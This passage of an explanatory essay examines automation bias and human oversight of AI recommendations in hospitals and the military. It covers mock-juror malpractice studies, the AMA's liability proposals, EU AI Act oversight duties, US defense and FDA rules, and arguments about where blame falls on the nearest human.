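How the radiologist worked also affected jurors' judgments. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study using the brain-bleed case, which involved nearly 300 mock jurors, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The radiologist missed the same bleed in both versions, but almost 75% of jurors found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when there had been two reviews.

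This gives hospitals a legal reason to have radiologists take a second look, although a quick glance could satisfy a jury without making patients much safer. If a hospital requires the second look but doesn't allow time for it, the rule will only produce a record that makes a later failure look worse.

These were hypothetical cases, and real juries hear expert witnesses and argue with one another before they decide. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. But doctors and insurers act on what they expect a jury to do, so even an exaggerated fear of blame could change how doctors treat AI advice.

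### What American doctors want

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA argues that if a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, that organization should be responsible for harmful errors that result.

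*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's earlier framework also criticizes indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract agrees to cover another's legal losses. A vendor can use these clauses to pass the cost of its product's mistakes to the hospital that bought it. Other contract terms can also protect developers. In an Alabama wrongful-death case described by Bettelheim, the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its license agreement left the final medical decisions to doctors.

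The AMA is right that responsibility should fall on whoever has control. A doctor can't check whether an AI received outdated laboratory results if the system doesn't show what it used, and the hospital that required the system is in a better position to demand that it does. But a legal shield for doctors who use a product "as intended" might encourage over-reliance. If following the AI counts as intended use and overruling it doesn't, doctors would be legally safer accepting bad advice than rejecting it. A better rule would protect any reasonable, documented decision, whether the doctor followed the AI or overruled it.

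The proposal would also remove some of the pressure on doctors to look carefully. Hospitals and device makers have a stake in the outcome. Hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring how well the systems perform, while AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is unusual for a law because it names automation bias as something overseers must be able to stay aware of. The European Commission's *Article 14* page also says that overseers must be able to override the system "in any particular situation". The Commission's *Article 26* page says that organizations using the systems must give human overseers "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A hospital that assigned a nurse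 to oversee an AI but gave the nurse no power to depart from its recommendations would have trouble showing that it complied with Article 26.

These duties are not yet in force. In 2026 the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards for complying with them were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives December 2, 2027, as the date for the high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. The rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, as Verfassungsblog explains.

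When the duties do apply, they will be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that awareness is a state of mind, and that a single bad decision can't prove automation bias because a doctor who accepts one wrong recommendation may have weighed it carefully. Experiments could show whether a system misleads its users, but repeating the original conditions for a court case would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine records of, for example, how quickly people made their decisions.

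Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the law misplaces the explicit duty about automation bias by putting it on developers, or at least by putting it only on them. Developers control the interface and the instructions, but the hospital controls the workload. A developer could treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice, which would leave an exhausted nurse aware of automation bias but without time to check the AI's advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest reading the law as requiring measures that make over-reliance less likely.

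Their other concern is overcorrection. Article 14 mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so a developer who wants to be legally safe has a reason to design a system whose users reject its advice too often. The harm would fall on the hospital and any patient whose doctor rejected a correct diagnosis, not on the developer.

The Act's most concrete requirement for an independent check applies only to remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt police and border authorities where this rule would be disproportionate. The Act has no similar rule for an AI that ranks emergency patients, perhaps because finding two qualified people could take longer than the patient can wait.

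US military policy is less specific. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human to approve every shot, though people often read it that way, and what is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. It also calls for realistic testing, training and controls that operators can understand. But the directive applies to weapons, so a system that only recommends targets to a commander may fall outside it, even if the commander approves nearly everything it suggests.

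The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of countries have endorsed it. It covers military AI more broadly and calls on states to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration isn't legally binding. It also doesn't specify how much time those people should have, which is a serious gap because training does little for an officer with 20 seconds per target.

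Under a 2016 US law, some decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated software for urgent decisions more strictly, partly because people under time pressure are more prone to automation bias. The FDA relaxed a different restriction in revised guidance from January 2026. It now doesn't enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

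Critical care physicians in the sepsis experiment did at least as well with a single recommendation as with a list, so the change is less worrying than it may sound. Independent review is the larger problem, because a doctor may be able to open the sources behind a recommendation but never have time to read them. The legal test is whether the software makes this review possible, so whether anyone does it depends on the hospital.

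### Can people do what the rules ask?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, raised a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that most people can't do the oversight these policies call for. People often fail to notice an algorithm's mistakes, and when they do override it, they often make the result worse. Green argued that requiring oversight anyway falsely reassures the public. He said it lets agencies justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying a person will catch its errors, and then blame that person when it fails.

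Much of the evidence supports him, including the trial of AI-trained physicians and the drone experiments. A legal right to override an AI doesn't enable people to tell when they should.

Human oversight can still be useful even if it often fails. The students who could inspect the tissue samples for themselves caught most of the AI's errors, and the West Point cadets followed wrong advice much less often than the public did. How well people oversee an AI depends heavily on the task and the conditions, so the claim that people can't do it is too strong as a general rule. A much better objection, and usually a correct one, is that nobody has shown that the particular people involved can do it in the setting in question.

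Green's own remedy reflects this. It would require evidence that human oversight works, rather than simply taking people out of the decision. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, then present evidence for its oversight plan, and the public or its representatives would review that case before the agency could go ahead. For a hospital, this would mean testing nurses and the AI together, with the usual number of patients and some planted errors, before relying on the nurses to catch real ones.

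The main argument against testing overseers is delay. If an AI would save lives, more people may die with each month of testing, and an army at war may not feel able to wait. That is a reason to keep the test short and begin with the most dangerous uses. It is a weaker reason to skip the test, because an organization that hasn't tested its overseers doesn't know whether people and AI together are saving lives. If the test shows that the overseers add nothing, the organization should stop presenting their approval as a safeguard. It would then have to justify using the AI on the basis of the AI's accuracy alone.

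### Blame and the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how, when such a safeguard fails, blame falls on the nearest human, even one who had little control over what went wrong. She compared the person supervising an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the supervisor protects the technology and the company behind it.

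Research on medical liability fits her account. In a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* article that Bettelheim quotes, Johns Hopkins researchers wrote that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see the operator as controlling the technology. They noted that people consistently considered physicians more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators. The Alabama license agreement had a similar effect by contract.

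One reply is that the nearest human is often the last person who could have prevented the harm, and that people take more care over a decision when they expect to answer for it. In support of the second point, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer automation-bias errors in a simulated flight task when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for other parts of the task. Removing all responsibility from doctors or soldiers could therefore make them less vigilant.

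That reply works only if the person could have done better, as the participants in the flight task could by checking their instruments. Blaming a reviewer who has 20 seconds per target doesn't give them more time, and it may teach everyone else to hide their doubts. The mock juries show that blame can also make it safer to agree with a machine than to judge its advice correctly most of the time. Accountability reduces over-reliance when people answer for the quality of their decisions, including their reasons, and it should extend to the managers who set the workload and the defaults.

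US aviation shows that protection and responsibility can coexist. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to NASA's confidential system can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though not for crimes or accidents. The reports reveal hazards that pilots would have hidden for fear of punishment. A hospital could protect nurses who report that they overruled an AI, or that they wish they had, and use the reports to find out when the AI's advice tends to fail.

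The most useful protection for a nurse in Hart's position would come before the harm. In Henderson, the patient was safe because a physician happened to be nearby. Rather than rely on chance, a hospital could let any nurse pause a fluid order for a few minutes after naming a specific danger, such as kidney failure, and require a doctor to come and decide. The supervisor could not cancel the pause, and the nurse would not face discipline if the doctor ordered the full dose. Because delay can kill a patient with sepsis, the hospital would need to limit the pause, start other treatment in the meantime and count the cases in which waiting did harm.
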